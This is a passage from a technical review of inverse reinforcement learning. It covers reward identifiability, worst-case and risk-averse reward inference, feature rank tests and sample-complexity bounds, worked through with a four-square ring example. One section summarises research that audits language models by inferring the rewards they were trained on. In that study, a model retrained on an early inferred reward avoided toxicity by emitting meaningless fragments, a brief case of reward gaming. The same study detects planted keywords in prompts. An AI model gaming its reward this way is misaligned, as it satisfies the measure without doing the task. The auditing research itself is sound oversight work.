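Deciding by the worst case protects against this, but it gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could conceivably be lava. They propose using the average over the worst few percent of the posterior instead, known as the conditional value at risk. This average takes very bad outcomes into account, whereas the value at risk only marks where the worst few percent begin. The average is also easier to optimise. Given a sample of rewards and known transition probabilities, the best policy can be found by linear programming, a standard and fast method.

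Brown and colleagues then let the user set a weight λ between 0 and 1 and maximise

λ × (average result) + (1 − λ) × (average of the worst few percent).

In the ring, the helper moves the agent if λ is above about 0.59. A car that detects an unknown object on the road should use a low λ, while a vacuum cleaner that detects an unknown floor pattern can use a higher one. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to environments with unknown transition probabilities.

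### A worst case without probabilities

An observer who doesn't trust a prior can still work with the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set, treat it as the true one, and give no estimate of the possible error. They propose that the observer first specify what the reward will be used for and how to measure the loss from a wrong answer, then pick the answer whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that purpose.

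How informative the data are depends on what they are used for. Unlimited data have an uninformativeness of zero for copying the soft-optimal agent in the original ring. But if rewards are between −1 and 1, the same data only show that the agent would gain between −0.34 and 1.24 by starting on square 3 instead of square 2. The safest estimate of this gain is the midpoint, 0.45, which can be wrong by at most 0.79. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the data could be wrong by twice as much.

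Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The observer, who doesn't know these values, wants to find out how much more Alice would get from a policy that always steers right than from one that always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. The observer has one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories. Across the rewards that fit all six, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fits the data could have been off by about 1.64. The guarantee holds but is weak here, because the range includes zero and the observer still can't tell which policy Alice would prefer.

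Their main theoretical result covers this kind of question, a comparison between two policies, when the observer has to estimate the policies and transition probabilities from data. With high probability, their algorithm's error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε. For tasks of H steps with n states and k actions, it needs on the order of

nkH⁵/(ε²ξ²)

trajectories from each policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, plus trajectories from the environments to estimate the transition probabilities. ξ is the margin by which at least one reward satisfies all the conditions that the data impose. If the observer insists that a demonstrator is exactly optimal, no reward can leave any margin, so the guarantee applies only if the observer allows the demonstrator to fall a little short.

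### Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, whose training shapes what they produce without recording an explicit goal. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies that used IRL to find inconsistent preferences in these models and faults in the rewards used to train them. Those studies inferred a single reward, while Bou and colleagues infer a posterior distribution over rewards in an experiment where they know the true reward.

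They took language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters and trained each one to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected a short completion from the trained model and another from the original. They treated each completion as a single action with no later consequences, which removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. The reward was a weighted sum of features, and the features were the numbers with which the language model itself represents the text. Each weight had a normal prior centred on zero. The likelihood was the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one completion to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

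P(trained model's completion preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward)),

where α sets how consistent the preferences are.

Instead of sampling from the posterior, Bou and colleagues approximated it with a normal distribution in which all the weights are independent. They also split the pairs of completions into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The table compares this with a single round for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

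| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the inferred reward favours the trained model | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty about single texts that comes from the weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |

The log-determinant measures the volume of the posterior on a logarithmic scale, so a lower value means a narrower posterior. Bou and colleagues take the fall from −196 to −897 as evidence that the reward has become much better identified. The fall looks large partly because the log-determinant adds up the log-variances of all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has one weight, the standard deviation of a typical weight is only about 16 percent smaller after five rounds than after one.

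A falling log-determinant also doesn't prove that the data have resolved the ambiguity. In the ring, the log-determinant of the posterior falls without limit as r₃ − r₁ becomes certain, even though the observer learns nothing about r₁ + r₃. The approximation that Bou and colleagues use treats the rewards as independent, so it can't represent a posterior that is narrow for the difference and wide for the sum, and it makes both narrow. After 2,000 useful steps, it would give r₁ a standard deviation of about 0.055, while the correct figure is 0.71. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the observer processes the data all at once or in five rounds, so any extra narrowing from the same pairs would have to come from the approximation.

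The behavioural test is more convincing. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, its text stayed coherent and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. The posterior also helped detect unreliable inputs. When Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected texts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier scored close to chance.

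Results were similar with a reward for helpfulness, where the inferred reward favoured the trained model in about 73 percent of pairs. In both experiments, the observer had each model's untrained version for comparison and a known reward to check the answer against, but an auditor examining a finished model of unknown purpose may have neither.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses a related uncertainty about how an AI system understands its environment. The paper examines the range of actions the system might take in a new situation, rather than trying to list every possible understanding.

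### Whether caution makes the observer useless

A common objection is that an observer who prepares for the worst will never do anything. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. The objection is stronger if rewards have no limits, because every action that depends on an unidentified part of the reward could then be arbitrarily bad. The helper in the ring could never rule out that moving the agent to square 3 would be disastrous.

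But the helper could never rule out that leaving the agent on square 2 would be a disaster either. The rule that compares every option with inaction favours inaction by design. The rule based on regret also counts the possible loss from doing nothing, and under that rule the helper moves the agent. Brown and colleagues likewise let the user measure losses against the demonstrator's performance, so that the robot is cautious about doing worse than the person it learned from.

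Caution can also have few drawbacks in practice. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated ground robot on demonstrations that kept almost entirely to asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud. A standard method gave grass a weight of −0.30 and mud a weight of zero, because the demonstrations included no mud. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass, and on one of the three test routes it spent 90 percent of its time in mud. The Bayesian version with a uniform prior avoided mud completely on two of the routes and reduced the time in mud from 31 to 21 percent on the third. Its path was much longer on one route (436 against 267) and similar in length on the other two.

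Such results depend heavily on the settings. The robot was supposed to give a terrain the lowest allowed weight if the posterior for that terrain was too uncertain. No terrain was uncertain enough to meet the threshold that Ellis and colleagues chose, so the robot used average weights throughout. Mud got −0.69 largely because the allowed weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5. With a stricter threshold, both mud and grass would have received −2, and the robot would no longer have preferred grass, which its demonstrator had at least seen, to mud.

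A cautious observer can also use the range of rewards to decide what to ask. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) apply the loss bound to each possible starting state. The robot asks for a demonstration where the bound is highest, updates the posterior and repeats until the bound is below a chosen threshold everywhere. For example, if a person places a vase in the middle of a table, the robot may not know whether the vase belongs in the middle or next to a cup, so it can ask about an arrangement where those are different places. On eight-by-eight grids with 48 features, this method reduced the loss faster than asking about random states.

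Such questions help only if the possible rewards predict different answers. In the ring, asking for more moves wouldn't help, so the helper would have to ask the agent to choose between starting on square 2 and starting on square 3.

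## Which rewards a choice of features makes identifiable

An observer who can neither change the environment nor question the agent can still shrink the consistent set by limiting which rewards to consider. Usually, the observer chooses d features before seeing the data and looks only for their weights. The features and the environment together determine whether unlimited data would reveal those weights, and the observer can work this out before watching the agent.

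### A test for a single environment

Suppose two sets of weights, w and w′, give a soft-optimal agent the same policy. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the two rewards differ by a potential shaping, so some function v satisfies

(w₁ − w′₁)φ₁(s, a) + … + (w_d − w′_d)φ_d(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every state s and action a.

The left side is a combination of the features. If no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping, w and w′ are equal, so the policy identifies the weights. If some nonzero combination is a shaping, adding any multiple of it to the reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

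Adding a constant to every reward is always a shaping. Some lists of features can add up to a constant, such as a list with one feature for each square of the ring. Such a list can at best identify the reward up to an added constant, and it does so when constants are the only combinations of its features that are shapings.

A computer can check this condition. With n states and k actions, a reward is a column of nk numbers. The shapings are all the combinations of n such columns, which come from stacking the tables I − γT_a for the different actions. The observer places the d feature columns next to them and computes the rank of the whole table. If no feature is a combination of the others, the weights are identified exactly when the rank is

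n + d, or n + d − 1 if the features can add up to a constant.

The number of quantities that stay free is n + d minus the actual rank. One weight may be identified even when others are not. A particular weight is identified if deleting its column lowers the rank.

The test applies to a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature. Even if the features passed the test, an optimal agent's policy would not determine the size of the weights.

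### Food, water and red squares

As shown earlier, the ring agent's steps can't reveal a reward of the form (p, q, p, q), with one number for the odd squares and another for the even ones.

Suppose there is food on square 1 and water on square 2, and the observer assumes that the agent cares about nothing else. The reward is then (f, w, 0, 0), where f is the food weight and w the water weight. This has the form (p, q, p, q) only if f and w are both zero, because squares 3 and 4 have zero reward, so both weights are identified. The observer can infer f from the agent's choice between squares 1 and 3, and w from its choice between squares 2 and 4. For the ring agent, this gives a food weight of −1 and a water weight of 0.

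Now suppose that squares 1 and 3 are red and the observer's two features are food and redness. The reward is (f + c, 0, c, 0), where f is the weight on food and c is the weight on red. The food weight is still identified, because the redness of squares 1 and 3 cancels when the agent chooses between them. The weight on red cannot be identified, because the agent stands on a red square every other turn whatever it does, so it would behave the same way for any value of c.

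Both lists have two features, so the number of features can't explain the difference. The second list, food and red, can express the ring agent's actual reward, (0, 0, 1, 0), with a food weight of −1 and a red weight of 1. An observer who uses that list has the right answer among the candidates but can't single it out. With food and water, the observer gets a single wrong answer, (−1, 0, 0, 0). Passing the test guarantees that at most one set of weights fits the policy, but it doesn't show that the agent cares about those features.

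| Features | Number of features | Rank needed | Actual rank | Weights identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food on 1, water on 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Both |
| Food on 1, red on 1 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Food only |
| Red on 1 and 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | None |
| Food on 1, water on 2, shade on 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Water only |
| One feature for each square | 4 | 7 | 6 | None, even up to a constant |
| Anticlockwise step from each square | 4 | 8 | 8 | All four |

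The ring agent's policy has only four independent probabilities, so it can determine at most four weights exactly. Having four or fewer weights is necessary for identifiability but doesn't guarantee it. The policy determines all four weights when the features are the four anticlockwise steps, but it doesn't determine the single weight when red is the only feature.

Rolland and colleagues write that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. This is true when the observer removes features from a list, because every combination of the remaining features was already possible. It needn't be true when the observer replaces one feature with another, as swapping water for red shows.

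The observer also has to check whether the features can add up to a constant. A successful list of features that can do so falls one short of n + d, and so do food and red. But no combination of food and red is constant across the four squares, so here the shortfall means that the data leave a real preference undetermined.

In this ring, redness is an exogenous variable, like the sunny days in the earlier farming example, so the agent's behaviour can't reveal the reward's weight on redness. Behaviour may reveal the weight on a feature that combines such a variable with the agent's own choice. For example, a farmer's records may reveal the weight on "working outdoors on a sunny day", because the farmer decides whether to work outdoors.

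### A second environment or a deadline

Rolland and colleagues give the matching test for two soft-optimal agents with the same reward in different environments. The weights are identified exactly when no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping in both environments, again apart from a constant. The table for this test has n more columns, so the required rank is 2n + d, or 2n + d − 1 if the features can add up to a constant. Two environments can together identify the weights even if neither does alone, as long as they leave different combinations undetermined.

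For the features food and red, the required rank is 10. The original ring and the slippery ring together give a rank of only 9, because slipping doesn't let the agent choose between odd and even squares. Pairing the original ring with one where only clockwise steps can fail, and they do so half the time, gives a rank of 10, which identifies both weights.

Giving the task a fixed number of steps can also help identify the reward, even within one environment. In *Learning true objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra to describe several kinds of identifiability for such tasks. The formula that links reward, policy and values gives a separate set of equations for each step, with the value after the last step fixed at zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can substitute that sum for the reward in these equations and solve for the weights.

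Suppose the ring agent knows that its task ends after a certain turn, and its reward is the same on every turn. On the last turn, only the immediate reward of each step matters. The agent has already received its reward for the square it began on, so it steps either way with equal chance from every square. The observer learns from this that both steps out of each square have the same reward, which was only an assumption in the endless task. On the turn before, the agent steps from square 2 to square 3 with probability 0.71, which shows that r₃ − r₁ = 1. Under the consistent reward with v = 0, the agent would have favoured square 3 even on the last turn, so the observer can rule that reward out. Two of the eight reward numbers remain free, compared with four in the endless task. These two are the levels of the odd and even squares, so the observer still cannot determine the weight on red.

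Cao and colleagues work out when a deadline makes an unchanging reward identifiable up to a constant. The observer must know the agent's reward for the state in which the task ends. If actions never fail and the agent can stay put in its starting state, the task needs to last only one turn longer than the agent takes to reach the farthest state. In a ring of four squares where the agent can stand still, three turns are enough. In a ring of five where the agent must move, their bound is 12 turns. In the original ring, no deadline is long enough, because the agent can return to its starting square only after an even number of turns.

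A constant reward does not explain every policy of a soft-optimal agent. In the ring, for instance, it would make the agent step either way equally often from every square. Researchers often illustrate the ambiguity of IRL by pointing out that a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal, but Kim, Garg and colleagues object in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this wrongly suggests that the reward is unidentifiable in every environment.

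### Rewards that depend only on the state

Observers also fix other kinds of structure in advance. Some are beliefs about the agent, which may be false. Others, such as the heuristics that Amin and Singh find in much of the early work on IRL, are conventions for choosing one of the rewards consistent with the behaviour, without assuming that it is the agent's own. A true belief improves predictions when the reward is transferred to a new environment, but there is no reason to expect a convention to do so.

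An agent's policy can contradict the assumption that its reward depends only on the state, but the ring agent's policy can't fully confirm it. An agent that got 0.9 for stepping from square 2 or 4 to square 3, and nothing for being in any square, would have the same policy until steps began to slip.

If no state-only reward fits the policy, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, so that the reward depends on the action as little as possible. This procedure returns a reward whatever the agent cares about, so the state-only assumption becomes a convention for choosing a reward.

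The best-known machine-learning method of this kind is adversarial IRL, which Fu and co-authors introduced in 2018. Kang explains how it works. The method gives each recorded transition from s to s′ a score,

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is supposed to become the reward and h the potential. A classifier uses this score to distinguish the agent's transitions from those of an imitator. It assigns a transition to the agent with probability exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the imitator's policy. The imitator is trained to produce transitions that the classifier attributes to the agent, and the two improve in turn. If the imitator ends up matching the agent exactly, the classifier can do no better than chance. The probability is then one half, which means that f = log π(a | s).

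So even perfect training yields only the log of the agent's policy, which the observer could have estimated by counting. To separate g from h, the method needs further assumptions, and Kang lists four:

- The reward depends only on the state.
- Actions never fail.
- The transitions link all the states, and the data cover them.
- Training reaches the exact equilibrium.

If any of these fails, the ambiguity from potential shaping returns. In the original ring the third one fails, so g could be (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 5, 1, 5) or any other reward that differs from these by a vector of the form (p, q, p, q). The slippery ring has the further problem that the exact equilibrium doesn't exist. From square 2, both steps can land on square 3, and the score for that transition is the same whichever step the agent chose. But the agent chooses the two steps with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33, so f can't equal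 the log of both.

Cao and colleagues also criticise the condition that Fu and co-authors placed on the environment. It doesn't state precisely what role the agent's actions play, and on some readings it is too weak. In an environment with a single action that can lead from any state to any other, all the states are linked. But the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour contains no information about its reward.

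### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists usually fix the reward of one anchor action in each state, as in the earlier example where every clockwise step in the ring is worth 0. This is equivalent to using one feature for each remaining action in each state. In the ring, these features are the four anticlockwise steps in the table above, and they pass the test.

Kang's proof shows how the anchor determines everything else. The anchor action's long-run value equals the state's value plus the log of the probability that the agent takes that action. Since its immediate reward is zero, it also equals the discounted value of the next state. Together these give

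V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ × (expected V of the next state after the anchor action).

This equation has exactly one solution, and the observer can compute it from the policy alone. In the ring, the observer follows the agent clockwise repeatedly and sums the discounted values of −log π at each square. This gives values of 7.17, 7.20, 7.62 and 7.70 for squares 1 to 4. The rewards for the anticlockwise steps then follow from these values.

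Under these values, the best starting square is square 4. If the observer had set the anticlockwise steps to zero instead, it would have been square 2. Under the agent's actual reward, it is square 3. All three rewards fit the policy perfectly, so an analyst who used the anchored values to decide where to place the agent would be relying on the observer's choice of which steps to set to zero.

van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method. Instead of fixing one action's reward, the observer can fix the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. For example, the rewards of all the actions in a state could be made to add up to zero. Whether this is a convention depends on where the average comes from. If the anchor action is to buy nothing and leave the shop, a reward of zero may be a reasonable belief. If a separate dataset records the actual rewards for actions chosen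 by the reference policy, the average is a measurement. The choice data fit equally well in every case, so the justification has to come from outside them.

Some predictions don't depend on the normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every consistent reward leads to the same prediction of how the agent will behave when some actions are removed, provided that the remaining actions have the same effects and the agent's discount factor stays the same. A hospital could, for instance, predict what physicians would choose if it withdrew a treatment. If the ring agent can no longer step from square 2 to square 3, its chance of moving from square 1 towards square 4 rises from 0.50 to 0.75 under every consistent reward.

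Predictions do depend on it when the effects of actions change. The next table gives the predicted chance that the ring agent chooses to step from square 2 to square 3. Any reward that depends on the step is based on the step the agent chooses.

| Assumption | Can the policy contradict it? | Slippery ring (truth 0.67) | Ring with standing still (truth 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the square | Yes | 0.67 | Depends on what the data leave free |
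| Only food on 1 and water on 2 matter | Yes | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Clockwise steps are worth 0 | No | 0.69 | None, as standing still has no inferred reward |
| All long-run values are 0 | No | 0.71 | None, for the same reason |

The state-only assumption is true of this agent, and it gives the right answer in the slippery ring. The food and water assumption gives the same answer there because it also gives the correct value of r₃ − r₁. The food and water assumption fails when the agent can stand still, because the comparison between odd and even squares then matters.

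### Rewards that change rarely or need few features

Observers often prefer simple rewards, such as those that are zero in most places. In the ring, the state-only rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) tie under this preference, because both fit the policy and have a single nonzero entry. Shehab and colleagues' 2025 paper on sparsity and rank priors describes the same ambiguity in an agent that moves from A to B, since the agent may like B or dislike A.

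Their own methods search for rewards that are simple over time. They let the reward change from step to step in a task of fixed length, which greatly increases the ambiguity. In a 50-step task on a five-by-five grid with five actions, the reward consists of 6,250 numbers, and the policy leaves 1,250 of them free.

The first method looks for the consistent reward that changes the fewest times. It starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that an unchanging reward can explain. It then repeats the search backwards from that point until it reaches the beginning. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

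They tested the method on such a grid with rewards that changed at five random times. The table shows averages over ten random reward functions. Agreement is 1 when the inferred stretches match the true ones and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Trajectories | Agreement with the true stretches | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
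| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The method needs millions of trajectories even on a 25-square grid. With fewer, it must allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a simpler reward fits. An observer who finds only one change therefore can't conclude that the agent's preferences were steady, because there may be too little data to detect other changes.

Shehab and colleagues justify the preference for few changes by Occam's razor. This preference is a convention for choosing a reward, because every policy has a consistent reward with the fewest changes, however erratic the agent. It would be a belief if the observer set a limit in advance, such as at most five changes, because the observer could then find from the policy that the limit was wrong. For an agent whose reward never changes, the rule adds nothing to the assumption of a constant reward. In the ring, it would leave the weight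 on red as free as before.

The second method infers the features as well as their weights, and looks for a reward that needs as few features as possible. Shehab and colleagues arrange the reward in a table with one column for each time step. If two features are enough, every column is a combination of the same two columns, so the table has rank 2 or less. Finding the lowest possible rank is computationally hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), a standard substitute that is practical to compute.

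This prior limits how the reward can vary over time, but it does little to distinguish between rewards that don't vary. If the reward is the same at every step, all the columns are identical and the rank is at most 1. Among the constant rewards consistent with the behaviour, the nuclear norm favours the smallest, which is a convention about size.

In the experiment, the true reward had two features, a home square and a water square, whose weights drifted at random. The method recovered both features accurately, but only after Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered pair with the true one. They needed this step because infinitely many pairs of features can produce the same rewards. An observer in the field has no true features to align with, so they could learn from the method that two features are enough, but not whether those are home and water or two mixtures of them.

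Mixtures do not hinder prediction, because they produce the same reward. Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards from the exact policy on an open grid and used them to predict behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares where every action left the agent in place 80 percent of the time. The scores measure how likely the true agent's behaviour is under each predicted policy, and values closer to zero are better.

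| Source of the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Reward whose weights follow a random walk | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed about 94 percent of the gap between the copy and the true reward on the first grid, and about 73 percent on the second. The prior was correct here because Shehab and colleagues built the reward from two features. The method that wrongly assumed an unchanging reward predicted worse than the copy on both grids, even though they had given it the true features.

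## How features reduce the data needed, and when they vary together

If a list of features passes the rank test, unlimited data would reveal the weights. Features also help when the log is short, because the observer has fewer numbers to estimate and more data for each.

Suppose a driver passes 100 junctions, and at each one chooses between a shady road and a sunny road that lead to the same place. The driver is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and values shade at 0.9, so the driver takes the shady road 71 percent of the time. The log contains 20 choices from each junction. An observer who allows every junction its own reward has to estimate 100 reward differences, each with a standard error of 0.49. An observer who assumes that only shade matters can pool all 2,000 choices to estimate one weight, with a standard error of 0.049, and can also predict what the driver will do at a junction that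 isn't in the log.

In any state, a choice that changes how much of a feature the agent gets is evidence about that feature's weight. The amount of data needed therefore depends more on the number of features, and on how much the agent's choices vary them, than on the number of states.

### Matching feature totals

An observer who only wants to imitate the agent can do so without finding the weights. Abbeel and Ng base their method on a policy's feature totals, which are the discounted amounts of each feature it can expect to collect:

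μᵢ(π) = expected value of φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a policy's long-run reward is w₁μ₁ + … + w_dμ_d, where μᵢ is the policy's long-run total of feature i. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same long-run reward for any set of weights. When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, two policies whose feature totals are at most a distance ε apart have long-run rewards that differ by at most ε.

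The observer has to estimate the agent's d totals from the log. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, then

2d/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ)

trajectories are enough for the imitator to come within ε of the agent's performance, except with probability δ. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had one feature, and about one block in ten carried a reward. The discount factor was 0.99, so long-run reward could not exceed 100. For an error of at most 10 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires about 100,000 trajectories. With one feature for each of the 16,384 squares, it would require about 44 million.

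Both figures are far too high for this grid. In the experiment, the imitator nearly matched the agent's performance after only a few trajectories. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks carried a reward. A simpler imitator, which copied the agent's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random, needed many more.

The method builds a collection of policies, starting with any one. At each step, it finds the weights under which the agent's totals exceed those of every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when that margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same totals as the agent. To follow a mixture, the imitator picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it.

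Suppose the agent in the ring starts on square 2 and the features are food on square 1 and red on squares 1 and 3. The agent's discounted total is 1.37 for food and 4.74 for red. If the first policy in the collection always steps to square 1 from the even squares, its totals are 4.74 and 4.74. The agent collects less food than this policy but the same amount of red, so the method uses a weight of −1 on food and 0 on red. The best policy for those weights always steps to square 3 and has totals of 0 and 4.74. The agent's totals lie on the line between those of the two policies, so the method stops. The imitator then follows the second policy with probability 0.71 and the first with probability 0.29.

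This imitator earns as much as the agent on average, but it doesn't act like the agent, because in any one run it always visits the same odd square. Its weights also differ from the agent's. The red weight is 0 when it should be 1, because every policy has the same red total. The food weight of −1 happens to be right, but if the agent preferred square 3 by a margin of 5 instead of 1, the food weight would still be −1 and only the proportions of the mixture would change.

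Abbeel and Ng don't claim that the learned weights are correct, though they found that the weights usually made sense. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The weight on collisions was positive for the style that involved hitting as many cars as possible and negative for the careful style. The careful driver was also supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the weights on those lanes were almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The resulting policy still spent more than twice as much time in the middle lane as in the left.

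### Estimating the weights

Feature totals can determine the weights if the observer also assumes that the agent is soft-optimal. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how much data this takes when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps, T, and no discounting. The observer has n independent trajectories and chooses the weights that minimise the loss

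L(w) = J(w) − (w₁m₁ + … + w_dm_d).

J(w) is the most that any policy could earn with weights w, including the entropy bonus, and mᵢ is the average total of feature i in the log. The loss is how far the logged behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour, leaving out the agent's own entropy bonus, which doesn't depend on w.

The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. For any one policy, the amount earned is a straight-line function of the weights. J(w) is the highest of these lines at each point, so it can only bend upwards. Subtracting another straight line doesn't change this, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a false minimum.

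For each weight, the slope of the loss is the corresponding feature's total for a soft-optimal agent with weights w, minus its average total in the log. The two totals are equal where the loss is lowest, so this method matches feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's does. But it can't match them by mixing two fixed policies. In the ring, the food weight must make a soft-optimal agent visit square 1 as often as the agent in the log did.

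Once the number of trajectories n is large enough, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most on the order of D/n plus a term that shrinks like 1/n², where D is called the effective dimension. If the agent is soft-optimal for some weighted sum of the features, and actions never fail, then D = λd, the temperature times the number of features. Under this bound, ten times as many trajectories are enough to make the excess loss ten times smaller, whereas earlier bounds, which shrank like 1/√n, required a hundred times as many.

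Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do much better in that setting. For any estimation method, even one that starts with rough knowledge of the weights, there are true weights for which the squared error is at least cλd/n with probability at least one half, where c is a constant. The two bounds therefore grow in the same way with d and n, up to logarithmic factors. The constants in the proofs are less helpful for planning a study, since they differ by a factor of nearly 100,000 at a 50 percent chance of failure. Standard large-sample theory gives an average squared error of D/n, which lies between the two bounds.

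The task length T doesn't appear in λd/n. Longer trajectories still help when they contain more informative choices, but this benefit is reflected in how the theorem measures error. If actions can fail, task length can matter more, because the number of trajectories the observer needs before the guarantee applies can contain an extra factor of T².

Random transitions also increase D, because the loss depends on what the agent collected, which is partly luck. In the slippery ring without discounting, D is about 1.66 times as large as it would be if the observer could ignore the slips. The observer could avoid this by choosing the weights that make the agent's recorded actions most probable, since the actions show what the agent was trying to do. But finding those weights isn't always a convex problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step task in which two sets of weights have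 losses of 1.29 and 1.48 on one trajectory, while the weights halfway between them have a loss of 1.64. It isn't known whether any method can be both fast to compute and as accurate as possible when transitions are random.

### How the bound measures error

The squared error in these results is not the ordinary squared difference between the estimated and true weights. The theorem multiplies it by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. With a single weight and curvature h, the theorem limits

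h × (estimated weight − true weight)².

The curvature is high if the agent often makes choices that change the feature total and doesn't always choose the same way. If the curvature is low, a large error in the weight can still satisfy the bound. In the ring, the curvature is about 19 times lower if the true difference between squares 3 and 1 is 5 instead of 1, so the same bound allows an error about 4.3 times as large.

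With several weights, each combination has its own curvature. The combinations with zero curvature are exactly those that the observer can't identify from the observed behaviour, such as the weight on red. The theorem assumes that there are no such combinations, or that the observer has set them aside. It covers combinations with very low curvature but guarantees little about them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this measure of error equals, up to a constant factor and the temperature, the mismatch between the agent's trajectories and those of a soft-optimal agent with the estimated weights. The theorem therefore mainly guarantees good imitation in the observed environment.

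### Two features that vary together

Low curvature often arises because two features rise and fall together. Suppose a health economist uses physicians' choices between pairs of treatments to infer how much weight they give to risk and to cost. The riskier treatment in a pair is usually also the more expensive one.

Assume that the physicians are soft-optimal at temperature 1, each choice has no later consequences, and the weights are small. The chance of choosing a treatment then changes almost in proportion to its advantage in reward, so estimating the weights is close to ordinary linear regression. Measure both differences so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. After n choices, the variance of each estimated weight is approximately

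(4/n) × 1/(1 − ρ²).

The second factor is 1 if the features are uncorrelated, about 5 if their correlation is 0.9, and about 50 if it is 0.99. The next table gives the standard errors after 400 choices.

| Correlation | Each weight | Sum of the weights | Difference between the weights | Choices needed for an error of 0.1 in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 | about 2,100 |
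| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 | about 20,100 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.10 | no limit | no number is enough |

Suppose the physicians have a weight of −0.3 on risk and 0 on cost. If the correlation between risk and cost is 0.99, the economist learns fairly precisely that the two weights add up to −0.3. But the standard error of each weight is more than twice the size of the true weight on risk, so the economist can't tell whether the physicians are avoiding risk or cost. At a correlation of 1, the economist can learn only the sum.

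The uncertainty has little effect on predictions about new treatments whose risk and cost rise together, because only the sum of the two weights matters there. It matters more for a treatment that is cheap but risky, since that prediction depends on the difference between the weights. When risk and cost have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference is 14 times that of the sum.

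The error bound in *Fast Rates* hardly reflects this problem. When errors are weighted by the curvature, the average squared error after 400 choices is 2/400 in each of the first three rows of the table, because the higher curvature for the sum exactly offsets the lower curvature for the difference. However, the economist needs at least ten times as much data before the guarantee applies when the correlation is 0.99 as when it is 0.9.

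In longer tasks, two features are hard to separate when the agent's choices change their totals in a correlated way. This can happen even if the features rarely occur in the same state, for example when every route to one also leads to the other.

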